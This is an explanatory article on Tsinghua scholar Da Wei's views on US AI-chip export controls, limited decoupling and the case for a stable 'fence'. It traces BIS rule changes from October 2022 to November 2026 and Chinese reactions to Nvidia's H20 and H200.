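# Da Wei on US export controls, technological decoupling and AI cooperation

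## Da Wei and the US chip controls he responds to

Da Wei (达巍) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who specialises in the United States. He is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and directs its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In recent years he has written and spoken, in Chinese and English, about how far the Chinese and American economies should separate, and about American technology restrictions as part of that separation. Most of these restrictions are export controls, which require a company to obtain a government licence before it sells listed goods, software or know-how abroad. In October 2022 the United States used these controls to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machinery for making them. Da is not a chip specialist, and he treats the controls as one case of the larger problem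 of how two rival powers can depend on each other less and still deal with each other.

### From a government think tank to Tsinghua

Da earned a bachelor's degree in Chinese literature and a master's in international relations at the University of International Relations in Beijing. He received his doctorate from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a government think tank where he worked for more than two decades. ThinkInChina's *DA Wei*, a profile written while he worked there, lists his earlier posts as CICIR's representative in Washington and director of its president's office. He headed CICIR's Institute of American Studies from 2013 to 2017, according to his official biography, CISS's *DA Wei*. He then spent about three years as assistant president of the University of International Relations before moving to Tsinghua in January 2021. Sinification's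 *How China Should Engage with the US and the World*, a newsletter translation of one of his articles, describes him as one of China's most respected US specialists and a relatively moderate voice.

In The Trialogue's *The advantages of limited decoupling*, an October 2024 interview for an American podcast, Da said that CICIR had about 200 researchers and perhaps as many other staff in his time. When the host, Peter Slezkine, asked which part of the government it was closest to, Da answered only that it was in the government and funded by it. Its researchers spent a lot of their time on policy papers for senior leaders. Da said the official think tanks were more like competitors, though Slezkine had assumed they divided this work among themselves. Several institutes write on the same question, and a paper's chances depend on its quality and timing.

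Da told Slezkine that he does much the same thing at Tsinghua, except that CISS does no classified research and nobody gives him contracts or guidance. He picks a subject, writes the paper and hopes that it reaches a senior leader's desk. Sometimes a leader or a ministry sends feedback. Da takes any feedback as a sign that somebody read the paper carefully, and positive feedback as a sign that they found it useful. They may then invite him to discuss it further. He gave the examples of his papers on the war in Ukraine, where he suggested that China do more to bring about peace and help with food security and nuclear safety, and his papers on what each outcome of the 2024 US election would mean for China. He received feedback on both but did not know which policies, if any, his advice had shaped. Another profile, CISS's *Vice Chair*, credits him with hundreds of policy papers for the government.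 Neither of his examples concerned chips, so his account does not show whether his views on export controls have reached anyone senior.

Da describes CISS as a small institute, but it is well connected. Its founding chair is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to the United Kingdom. CISS also works on AI through talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and through a podcast. The first episode, CISS's *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026), discussed shared AI risks and the chip controls. Da's deputy, Xiao Qian, hosted it, and Da was not among the guests, so his colleagues' statements about AI do not necessarily reflect his views.

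### Neither a spokesman nor an outsider

Da says things that a government spokesman probably wouldn't. In Pekingnology's *Da Wei on China-U.S. Relations*, the transcript of a November 2023 CISS podcast, he granted that the US Navy has a legal right to sail through the Taiwan Strait, because most of the strait is high seas, but objected that the voyages are politically provocative. In *China-U.S. Detente*, Da (2021) wrote that Beijing had rejected "strategic competition" as a name for the relationship but still needed to explain what kind of relationship it wanted. He also warned readers in China, in *Dynamics and Lessons of the “New Normal” in Sino-U.S. Relations*, that their country was at particular risk of treating too many things as matters of national security.

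But he makes these points as an insider in China's policy establishment. The 2023 essay bases its argument on quotations from President Xi Jinping and credits China's "resolute and forceful struggle" for the calmer state of relations. In February 2026 he travelled to New York for a round of Track II dialogue, regular talks between scholars and former officials who do not formally represent their governments. According to CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting* (2026), the other members of the Chinese delegation included a former deputy governor of the central bank and a former deputy head of the military's office for international cooperation.

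His work in 2026 is closer still to official language. On 14 May Xi proposed to President Donald Trump, who was visiting Beijing, that the two countries define their relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability". Eight days later CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026) announced a 23-page academic article on that concept by Da and a doctoral student, Zhou Wuhua. An outsider cannot tell whether they wrote it quickly or had been working on the idea beforehand. In September, Da's *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* (2026) presented the same idea to American readers of *Foreign Affairs*. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that a former head of China analysis at the CIA suggested Beijing had probably approved the essay.

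That suggestion is an informed guess, and Semafor's short report gave no evidence for it. It is compatible with what Da told Slezkine, since a scholar who chooses his own subjects for internal papers may still need approval, or at least a good sense of the limits, before he publishes in an American journal on the eve of a summit. Da agreed with Slezkine's remark that people in Beijing cannot say certain things publicly about Taiwan and the South China Sea.

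So his statements are decent evidence of what a well-placed, moderate Chinese expert thinks and considers safe to say, but weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do. He also often makes claims about what "many in China" believe, which may or may not be his own view.

### What the October 2022 rules restricted

A developer trains an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. This takes a vast amount of almost entirely simple arithmetic, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs) because they perform many calculations at once. A large model needs thousands of GPUs working together, so how fast they exchange data matters as well as how fast each one calculates. Running a finished model for users also takes many GPUs, but memory speed matters more than it does in training. A country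 with few good chips can still do AI research, but it will train large models more slowly and serve fewer people.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls. An exporter of a controlled item applies to BIS for a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse, so a licence requirement is not in itself a ban. How much trade continues depends on how BIS judges the applications, and for some destinations it starts from a presumption of denial.

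Before 2022 BIS mostly restricted sales to companies it named, and other companies could mostly keep buying. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that during the first Trump administration BIS added firms such as the telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In 2020 BIS also claimed authority over chips that any firm in the world produced for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment.

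The rules of 7 October 2022 instead set technical thresholds for China as a whole. The chip thresholds covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, two leading GPUs for AI. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and slowed the connection between chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model, which suggests how much can depend on exactly where a threshold is set.

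If the rules had stopped there, China could have tried to make its own substitutes. Much of the package was aimed at that possibility. American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* describes licence requirements for equipment bound for three kinds of advanced production:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16/14-nanometre generation (a smaller number means a newer and denser process)
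- NAND memory, which stores data permanently, at 128 layers
- DRAM, a chip's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the maker packs the circuits.

BIS also restricted supplies to Chinese firms that build chipmaking tools, so that China could not easily replace foreign tools with its own. It also required "US persons", a legal category that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the main American toolmakers, had to withdraw their American staff from Chinese plants, including those of SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. The withdrawal hurt the plants quickly because the machines need constant attention from engineers who know them.

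Washington acted alone at first, although Japanese and Dutch companies make some of the most important chipmaking equipment. American Affairs reports that the Japanese and Dutch governments had wanted the threshold set at 10 nanometres or below. Reports that SMIC had made chips with some layers at 7 nanometres alarmed the Pentagon, and the talks broke down when the United States chose 16/14 nanometres. The two governments tentatively agreed to similar controls in January 2023. In his essay for Chinese readers, Da later cited Dutch cooperation over chips as something China had not wanted and had failed to prevent.

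### The small yard and the high fence

The United States justifies the controls first on military grounds. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China seeks to put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. A chatbot company and a weapons laboratory can use the same GPU, and the Congressional Research Service notes that China's policies blur the line between civilian and military organisations. If BIS cannot tell the buyers apart, a list of military firms will always miss some, and a threshold for the whole country looks more sensible. The stated aims also include keeping the American lead in advanced chips and AI, and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities.

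In late 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the policy its best-known description, "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of controlled technologies, which is supposed to be narrow, and the fence is the strictness of the controls. Ordinary trade can go on outside the yard. The description fits the wider aim of Biden's officials, who, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), accepted that neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic consequences and sought "competitive coexistence" rather than dominance.

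Sullivan's other statements are harder to reconcile with a small yard. According to American Affairs, he said that the United States meant to hold an absolute lead over China in key sectors, replacing the earlier "sliding scale" standard. He named computing, biotechnology and clean technology as "force multipliers" and called leadership in each a national security imperative. Sullivan did not propose to restrict everything in these very large fields, but the goal of an absolute lead sets no obvious limit on the controls, since any threshold will need revising as the technology improves. BIS has revised the rules several times, up to the restriction on China's remote access to advanced computing that Kurland (2026) discussed in November in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

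In *Strategic decoupling and its implications for US China relations*, an RSIS commentary from September 2025, Da wrote that many in China believe the United States is trying to obstruct or at least delay their country's development. This is partly right about the October 2022 rules, which explicitly aimed to slow China down in certain technologies. But the rules were limited in scope. American Affairs, which is critical of the controls, says they affected only cutting-edge capabilities and left Chinese firms free to expand in the older kinds of chip that make up most of domestic demand.

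### Da's main texts

Da says little about chips in most of his published work. His 2021 essay came out before the October rules. China-US Focus' *Interview with Da Wei* (2025), given at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, deals mainly with Trump's foreign policy and does not mention chips. The passages most relevant to the controls are a few minutes of the Trialogue interview and a paragraph of the commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

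Da's more recent texts are about the US-China relationship as a whole. *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship* (Da, 2025) starts from the repeated cycle of confrontation and détente. In an interview accompanying his April 2026 lecture at Peking University, published as Yenching Academy's *China-US Relations*, he described the present situation as "mutual assured disruption", adapting the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to CISS, he also discussed AI competition, among other subjects, in a public conversation with the economist Tom Orlik in mid-2026.

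| Date | Text | Language | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2021 | Da, essay on US–China détente | Chinese and English | Policy readers in both countries |
| November 2023 | Pekingnology, transcript of the CISS podcast | English | International |
| 1 December 2023 | Da, essay in *The Paper*, a Chinese news outlet | Chinese, with an English translation | Domestic |
| October 2024 | The Trialogue, podcast interview | English | American and international |
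| 1 September 2025 | RSIS, commentary on strategic decoupling | English | International policy readers |
| 18 September 2025 (published 9 October) | China-US Focus, Xiangshan Forum interview | English | International |
| October 2025 | Da, essay on a "normal relationship" in *Foreign Affairs* | English | American policy readers |
| May 2026 | CISS, notice of the article with Zhou Wuhua | Chinese (article) | Chinese academics and officials |
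| September 2026 | Da, essay on détente in *Foreign Affairs* | English | American policy readers |

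## Limited decoupling and the case for predictable controls

By October 2024 Da had come to accept some decoupling, the deliberate reduction of ties between the two countries. He told Slezkine in The Trialogue interview that two or three years earlier he had opposed any kind of decoupling. The change applied only to economic ties. On contact between people, including students, tourists and marriages, he still thought "the more the better". He did not say what had changed his mind. The timing would fit the October 2022 rules, but his reasons concerned interdependence in general, not chips.

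### Why some decoupling might help

Da thinks that the two economies cannot return to the closeness of the 2000s, when people called them "Chimerica". That closeness was good for business, but it left each country relying on the other and cost some workers their jobs. Relying on each other also became frightening once the two governments had political disputes or a security conflict. Both now want a more complete economy at home. Da doesn't think this is purely a quarrel with China, since he doubts that the United States wants to rely on Mexico, Canada or Europe either. Under what he calls limited decoupling, each side would rely on the other somewhat less, and both could "feel safe or comfortable". He said complete decoupling would be a disaster for everyone.

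The argument assumes that both countries can feel safe at some level of dependence, but Da does not say what that level is or how they would find it. The events of 2025 support him only in part. That April, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. Americans did feel unsafe, but their dependence also led Washington to negotiate. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed that the return of Nvidia's H20 chip to the Chinese market in July was part of the rare-earth negotiations. If the two countries had already decoupled until they felt safe, they would have had less reason to make that deal. Da seems aware of the problem. In his RSIS commentary two months later, he warned that decoupling may weaken the will to negotiate, and he urged both sides to preserve as much economic, technological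 and social connection as they could.

Da describes limited decoupling as something both countries want, but Washington alone decides what the chip controls cover, and one of its aims is to stay ahead of China. A level of separation that reassures American officials could easily alarm Chinese ones.

### A fence that stays where it is

Slezkine then suggested that the two countries were living in a suburb of yards and fences, and only had to settle the size of each yard and the height of each fence. "Exactly," Da replied, but he mainly wanted the fence to stay in roughly the same place, so people would know where the boundary was and could cooperate outside it. He did not much care how big the yard was. He said that if the fence moved "every day, every month, every year", everybody would be nervous and do nothing.

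Washington's "small yard, high fence" slogan describes how many goods are controlled and how strictly. Da is concerned with how often the list of controlled goods changes, and with how little warning. These can vary separately. BIS could expand the list once and then leave it unchanged for a decade, or it could keep the same list and start refusing licences that it used to grant. Da's point is that a company trading in uncontrolled goods needs some confidence that they will still be uncontrolled when its investment pays off.

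He is best read as saying that, within limits, a larger yard with a settled boundary is better than a smaller one with a shifting boundary. Size must still matter to him, because a yard that covered most of the economy would amount to the complete decoupling he calls a disaster. A Chinese AI laboratory might well disagree with him, since the chips inside the yard are the ones it most wants.

Chinese state media usually object to the controls themselves. In November 2024, within weeks of Da's interview, *'Small Yard, High Fence'* (Tang, 2024), a commentary for a state science newspaper, presented the policy as an obstacle to scientific and technological progress. An earlier opinion piece by 席伟健 (Xi Weijian), *美打造“小院高墙”是注定徒劳的政治短视行为*, called the policy short-sighted and futile in its title and dismissed Washington's promise to restrict only the most advanced products as a "minimally invasive"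 form of suppression. Both writers would consider the controls illegitimate even if they were stable.

Complaints closer to Da's have since appeared in similar outlets. In *U.S. chip policy on China*, an opinion piece for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Moretti (2026) called the American approach flawed and unstable. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Chinese experts wanted Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Unlike these critics, Da seems willing to accept the controls if they remain stable.

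### How often the fence has moved

The US controls have kept changing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes them as expanding "in fits and starts" since October 2022. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, complains that officials changed their minds twice in about two years about which Nvidia chips were acceptable.

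| Date | What changed | Effect on the fence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS adopts new performance tests that cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Moves outward | Triolo; Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and puts 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List | Moves outward | Triolo; Congressional Research Service |
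| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and says in May that it will not enforce it | Moves outward, then back | Morrison Foerster |
| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20 and presumes that it will refuse them | Moves outward | Triolo |
| July 2025 | BIS drops a recent licence requirement for chip-design software | Moves back | Congressional Research Service |
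| July–August 2025 | Washington lets H20 sales resume and takes 15% of the proceeds | Gets lower | RSIS; Congressional Research Service |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of the much stronger H200 | Gets lower | Triolo |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centres abroad | Moves outward | Morrison Foerster |

Some of these reversals were very quick. The software controls were imposed and lifted within about a month, according to Taipei Times (2025). The H200 decision took longer. Trump announced it on social media on 8 December 2025 (Kuo, 2025, *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*). Formal approval followed on 13 January 2026 and, according to Mahmood (2026), required that the chips be for non-military use and be tested by an outside laboratory.

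The rule of 16 November 2026 is harder to classify. Chinese developers who could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, a small number for a company that trains large models. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

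BIS (2026) presents this as a repair to the existing fence, to stop companies from getting around restrictions already in force. A Chinese company with a contract in Malaysia would say that the fence had moved. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the November change greatly extended the limits on where chips may go while closing a gap in the limits on who may use them. Da's image of a fence does not settle which of these limits should stay fixed.

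### Planning around the H20

Suppose a Chinese chatbot company decides in January 2025 to build a data centre around the H20. The choice is sensible because Nvidia designed the chip to comply with the October 2023 thresholds, and although the chip calculates slowly, its fast memory suits answering users' questions. The company orders servers, writes software for Nvidia's chips and plans to open in the autumn.

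Suppose a Chinese company is waiting for Nvidia's H20 chips when deliveries stop in April. It can keep waiting, rent chips abroad or rewrite its software to run on Huawei's chips. If it waits, it hears from Nvidia in July that sales can resume, but Beijing then begins a security investigation of the H20, which the South China Morning Post describes as leading to a de facto import ban. In December Trump approves sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to DW (2026). The company's original plan would then be out of date even if the H20s arrived.

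In practice, companies rushed to order the H200. DW, citing Reuters, reported that they had ordered more than two million chips at $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Beijing then restricted these purchases too, and according to AI Central, Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

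If BIS had put the H20 inside the yard in 2023 and left it there, the imaginary company would have had worse chips but a better plan, because it would have built around Huawei's hardware from the start. This is more or less what Da means by predictability. But from August 2025 Beijing stood in the way, and the company would not have got the chips even under a perfectly stable American rule. Da asked both sides to stabilise the fence, though people who quote the idea could easily take it as a complaint about Washington alone.

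The H200 orders also count against his prediction that companies will do nothing when export controls keep changing. Chinese buyers had just seen the H20 go off sale, come back and go off again, yet they ordered nearly three times as many H200s as Nvidia had. They may have been hurrying to buy before the rules changed again.

The damage to trust may take longer to appear. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that Beijing knew it could not rely on American technology that "could be limited at any time" (Taipei Times). In April 2026 the AI company DeepSeek announced a switch to Huawei's chips. After the November halt, a Chinese industry analyst said that companies which had planned on the H200 would have to revise their computing plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).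 These are signs of the effect Da describes, but a permanent ban would also have pushed companies towards Huawei, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift comes from unpredictability and how much from the restrictions themselves.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

The main objection to Da's proposal is that BIS had good reasons to change its rules. Nvidia had met the 2022 test by slowing the connections between its chips, so in 2023 BIS switched to total processing performance and to performance density, which takes account of the chip's size. Nvidia then removed much of the H20's computing power but kept its fast memory. The loss mattered less than it first seemed, because developers came to use more of their computing power for running models, where memory matters most, and officials decided that the H20 was too useful as well. If BIS had kept the 2022 rule, China could have gone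 on buying the H800, which was good enough for DeepSeek's language model.

Thresholds also become outdated as the industry improves. A chip that was exceptional in 2022 is ordinary four years later, so a fixed threshold covers a growing share of the market, even though a determined designer can still find a way around it. Triolo argues that some thresholds were out of date from the start, because BIS set the limit for advanced logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation when the leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. He would move the limit to 3 or 2 nanometres and count only Nvidia's newest designs as cutting-edge.

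Triolo's larger claim is that the yard has outgrown its purpose. He says officials brought in whole supply chains by treating such broad fields as matters of national security. He sees no evidence that any army has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI, and he points out that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules. Every Chinese plant that cannot buy American tools becomes a place for Chinese toolmakers to test and improve their own. Triolo is a partner at a business consultancy, and many of the costs he lists fall on American companies. He also disagrees with Da more than it might seem, because Da would accept a large yard if it stayed the same, while Triolo thinks the present one is in the wrong place and that Washington should shrink it.

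People who want tighter controls focus mainly on the quantity of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei produced about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and will produce only 2 percent as much in 2027. It also estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates that if Washington enforced strict controls and ended H200 sales, the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. If Washington took a more transactional approach, the US advantage would fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Triolo responds that Chinese models have kept improving anyway, and these estimates do not measure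 model quality.

The two camps also disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Rhodium Group describes a view, held by the AI company Anthropic and many China hawks, that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors and that the United States has only a short time to use its lead. On that view, a rule that helps Chinese companies plan is a mistake. Someone who expects AI to advance more gradually can give more weight to predictability, because there will be more years to benefit from it.

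### Could the rules change predictably?

Da asked for a "relatively stable" fence, which leaves room for some change. Triolo's remedies suggest how it might work: a standing panel of technical advisers, regular reviews of the thresholds and a sliding scale that follows the industry. BIS could, for instance, announce that China may buy chips two generations behind the best. The permitted chip would change every year or two, but companies could anticipate the change.

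This would deal with outdated thresholds. It would do less about chips that Nvidia designs to fit just under the limit, since the company could sell each one until the next review. Advance notice also has a drawback. The Congressional Research Service points out that BIS takes time to write rules, and that Chinese companies can use the warning to stockpile. BIS would therefore want to keep the power to act suddenly, and the value of the arrangement would depend on how rarely it used that power.

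Current practice is far from this. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS is taking public comments afterwards. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Another measure, which extends the controls to affiliates of companies on the Entity List, has been suspended since November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension only until 10 January 2027, and cited a law that lets the agency make such changes without prior notice. China has also suspended its export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension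 of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). These extensions help prevent escalation, but they are too short for companies to plan factories around.

Stable controls would also require both governments to stop bargaining over them, and neither seems ready to. Washington has traded chips for rare earths. Beijing reportedly wants it to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, so accepting fixed controls would mean giving up hope of looser ones. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), an agency report, quotes Trump defending a delay in acting against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. He said quicker action could have caused "a blow-up with China". Rhodium Group expects a "muddled path", in which fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House keep the United States from committing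 to either strict controls or trade.

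## How US pressure changes Chinese perceptions of threat

In his September 2025 commentary for RSIS, Da wrote that many Chinese believed the United States was holding their country back and had largely stopped waiting for it to change its policy. Three administrations in a row had treated China as a strategic competitor, and even the Chinese analysts who most favored engagement no longer expected a reversal. They were now debating how China should respond.

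A year later he thought that the fear had eased, although trust had not grown. In Phoenix Weekly's *中美关系进入“调适期”* (2026), an interview published during Xi's September visit to Washington, he said that before Trump's second term China had naturally seen American actions as an existential threat to its development and political security. Since then people had begun to think that the United States might want to contain China but be unable to. He attributed this change to DeepSeek's success, China's retaliation against the 2025 tariffs and its use of rare earths.

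Da cites no polling for either description, and by "China" he probably means officials and experts more than the public. Other observers have noticed something similar, though. Foreign Affairs' *Will China Escalate* (2025) reported that the belief that China faced no existential American threat had helped to steady policy in Beijing. After the September 2026 summit, the US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed export controls in their trade talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributed this to China's growing confidence in its own chips, in remarks that Guancha's *“芯片问题未随这对表亲上主桌，中国内功更强了”* (2026) quotes from the South China Morning Post. By then Beijing was also restricting imports of Nvidia's chips, so it had less reason to complain that Washington would not sell them.

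Da's own view of the rivalry is calmer than the opinion he reports. In his December 2023 essay, he called it a mistake to see a battle between the world's first and second powers, and argued that people in China exaggerated what the contest was about. China wants to keep developing, he wrote, and whether its gap with the United States widens or narrows is not the most important thing. He still accepted that Washington was competing with China to preserve its hegemony, and that the two countries compete in AI, chips and aircraft engines.

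### Where to set the flood warning

To securitise an issue is to treat it as a matter of national security. Da explains the risk of doing this too readily by comparing it to a flood warning. Experts have to decide how high a river must rise before they sound the alarm. If they set the level too high, people are unprepared when the river floods. If they set it too low, the alarm goes off at every small rise and people use up resources they may need later. Governments can make either mistake, because what counts as a security problem depends partly on the facts and partly on how people perceive them.

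Da worries more about false alarms in China than in the United States because China is the weaker side. The United States has more tools and spare resources, so it can tolerate some wasted effort. On his visits there in 2023, he noticed that rivalry with China was mainly a concern in Washington, while business, research and domestic politics carried on much as before. In China, the rivalry affected much more of society.

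In Da's account, outside pressure frightens officials, who then favour security over development. This makes society less lively and inventive and harms growth, which China most needs to withstand the pressure. He concludes from the twentieth century that great powers rarely defeat each other directly, and that changing strategy under pressure can be more dangerous to them. In 2025 he blamed "internal policy distortions driven by fear". He names no country, though the Soviet Union is presumably one he has in mind. He also warns that a frightened government may judge every other country by its relations with Washington and lose partners it needs.

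The comparison with a river leaves out that sounding the alarm may well make a rival more threatening. China's licensing of rare earths, for instance, made Americans feel less safe, and they started looking for other suppliers. The comparison also doesn't help much in deciding where to set the alarm level, and Da gives no test for telling foresight from excessive fear. Somebody who argued in 2014 that China must make its own chips in case the United States cut it off might have sounded alarmist, but the October 2022 rules would have proved that person right.

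Others in Beijing share his concern. In September 2026 Yu Tiejun of Peking University warned of "over-securitization of almost everything" (Ang, 2026, *The U.S. should be 'more confident' and less worried about losing ground*). But Yu was urging Americans to be more confident about competing in technology, while Da had aimed his warning at his own side, which is less common and probably harder.

### Losing interest in each other

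Da's 2025 commentary considers what happens when China and the United States no longer see each other as necessary. From the 1980s, China's leaders believed that prosperity depended on joining the world economy, and especially on ties with the United States. From the 1990s, American policymakers believed they needed China to do well in an "Asia-Pacific century". Under what Da calls strategic decoupling, each country plays a smaller part in the other's long-term plans, or none, though trade can continue. A Chinese planner, for example, may expect exports to America to hold up next year and still write a ten-year plan that doesn't count on them.

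Psychological decoupling may follow, as officials and the public grow used to a worsening relationship and lose the will to repair it. Da thinks this makes negotiation harder, because a government has less reason to compromise over ties it considers undesirable, unattainable or expendable. He cites as evidence the tariffs of April 2025, which reached 145 percent on the American side and 125 percent on the Chinese side. He found it plausible that both leaderships were mentally prepared to lose all trade with each other.

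He then extends the argument to Taiwan. He writes that Beijing held back for decades because it hoped for peaceful reunification and did not want to break with Washington. If it cares less about a break, it may take "a more proactive posture". He thinks Trump's unpredictability and the rhetoric of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, make this more dangerous. The chip controls may add to the problem, although Da does not say so. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, and the less China relies on such chips, the less a war would harm its AI industry.

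The tariff example is weaker than it seems, because the two governments were negotiating in Geneva within weeks and have kept talking since. Da himself says the pain of the tariffs drove them to Geneva. By November 2026 he was saying that relations had proved more resilient than many people expected, according to Yicai Global's *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says* (2026).

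A remark he made at the Xiangshan Forum two weeks after the commentary fits these events better. According to China-US Focus' *Stability Without Improvement*, he said that both sides lacked strong incentives to improve relations but were concentrating on managing risk. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) similarly describes Beijing as more interested in strengthening its long-term position than in a breakthrough with Trump. So strategic decoupling seems to have made the talks less ambitious without ending them.

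Da's argument that decoupling would weaken Beijing's restraint over Taiwan is still untested. He assumes that concern for relations with Washington is an important restraint, but he doesn't compare it with the risk of losing a war, which would remain even if the two countries traded very little.

### When confidence helps and when it hurts

Da also sees benefits in decoupling. It may "force" China to make painful changes it needs anyway, such as raising domestic demand and improving conditions for business. He says technological decoupling has produced real advances in Chinese science, and he attributes to "many" the stronger view that American pressure was an "unexpected blessing". He hopes Chinese leaders will treat fewer economic questions as security questions and leave more to the market if they come to see the American turn inward as a change in policy towards the whole world and feel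 surer of their own position.

The same confidence can bring both the danger and the benefit. An official who believes that China will prosper whatever Washington does has less reason to panic over the next export control, but also less reason to make concessions to prevent it. Da does not say which effect will be stronger. From his argument, this seems to depend on how much China still stands to lose. While exports and foreign technology matter to China, a confident government can bargain calmly and will still want a deal. If it came to believe that it could do without them, it would have one less reason for caution, which would matter most in a crisis over Taiwan.

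Two of the three reasons Da gives for China's confidence are acts of retaliation, a less secure source than growth and better technology at home would be. He told Phoenix Weekly that the balance created by rare earths may not last. If the United States finds other supplies, the contest could escalate again, and China would need a new way to strike back. Confidence based on retaliation also depends on treating trade as a weapon, a habit Da hopes greater confidence will end. In his April 2026 interview with the Yenching Academy, he conceded that securitised economic ties are "by no means an ideal state", but he valued the restraint they put on both sides.

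So far, rising confidence has not led Beijing to treat chips as less of a security issue. In July 2025, when DeepSeek and rare earths had already raised Chinese confidence, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to spy through a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. Security may have been partly a pretext for protecting Chinese chipmakers.

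### From the H20 to the H200

Da used the H20 to illustrate suspicion of US motives. When Washington allowed sales again that July, he wrote, companies that relied on American chips were pleased, but other people said the United States was trying to make China dependent again and that China should resist the temptation. He reported both reactions without taking a side.

Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, a newsletter written that week, describes the same split in more detail. Most people in the industry still considered the H20 the best available chip for running trained models, and companies rushed to order it. Online commenters wanted China to reject Nvidia and rely on its own chips. Anonymous comments are poor evidence of national opinion, but American officials had given these commenters some grounds for their view. The officials had more or less admitted that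 they were allowing the H20 because it was a weakened product and because they wanted to hold Huawei back, and their remarks spread quickly on Chinese social media.

The H200 made the choice harder because it was good enough for training advanced models. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach surveyed the arguments in Chinese state media and related commentary. Supporters of buying the chip argued that Chinese developers lacked computing power and would fall further behind without it. Opponents pointed first to what had happened to the H20. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not restore trust, since companies would still fear that Washington might cut them off again. Other writers worried that Nvidia would take customers whom Chinese chipmakers needed in order to improve, or that its chips were insecure.

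The most technical Chinese objection to the H200 concerned CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A company that builds its models on CUDA must rewrite and retest a lot of code before it can switch to Huawei's chips, so each Nvidia purchase makes the next one more likely. American supporters of the sales, including Huang and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, had openly presented this dependence as an advantage for the United States.

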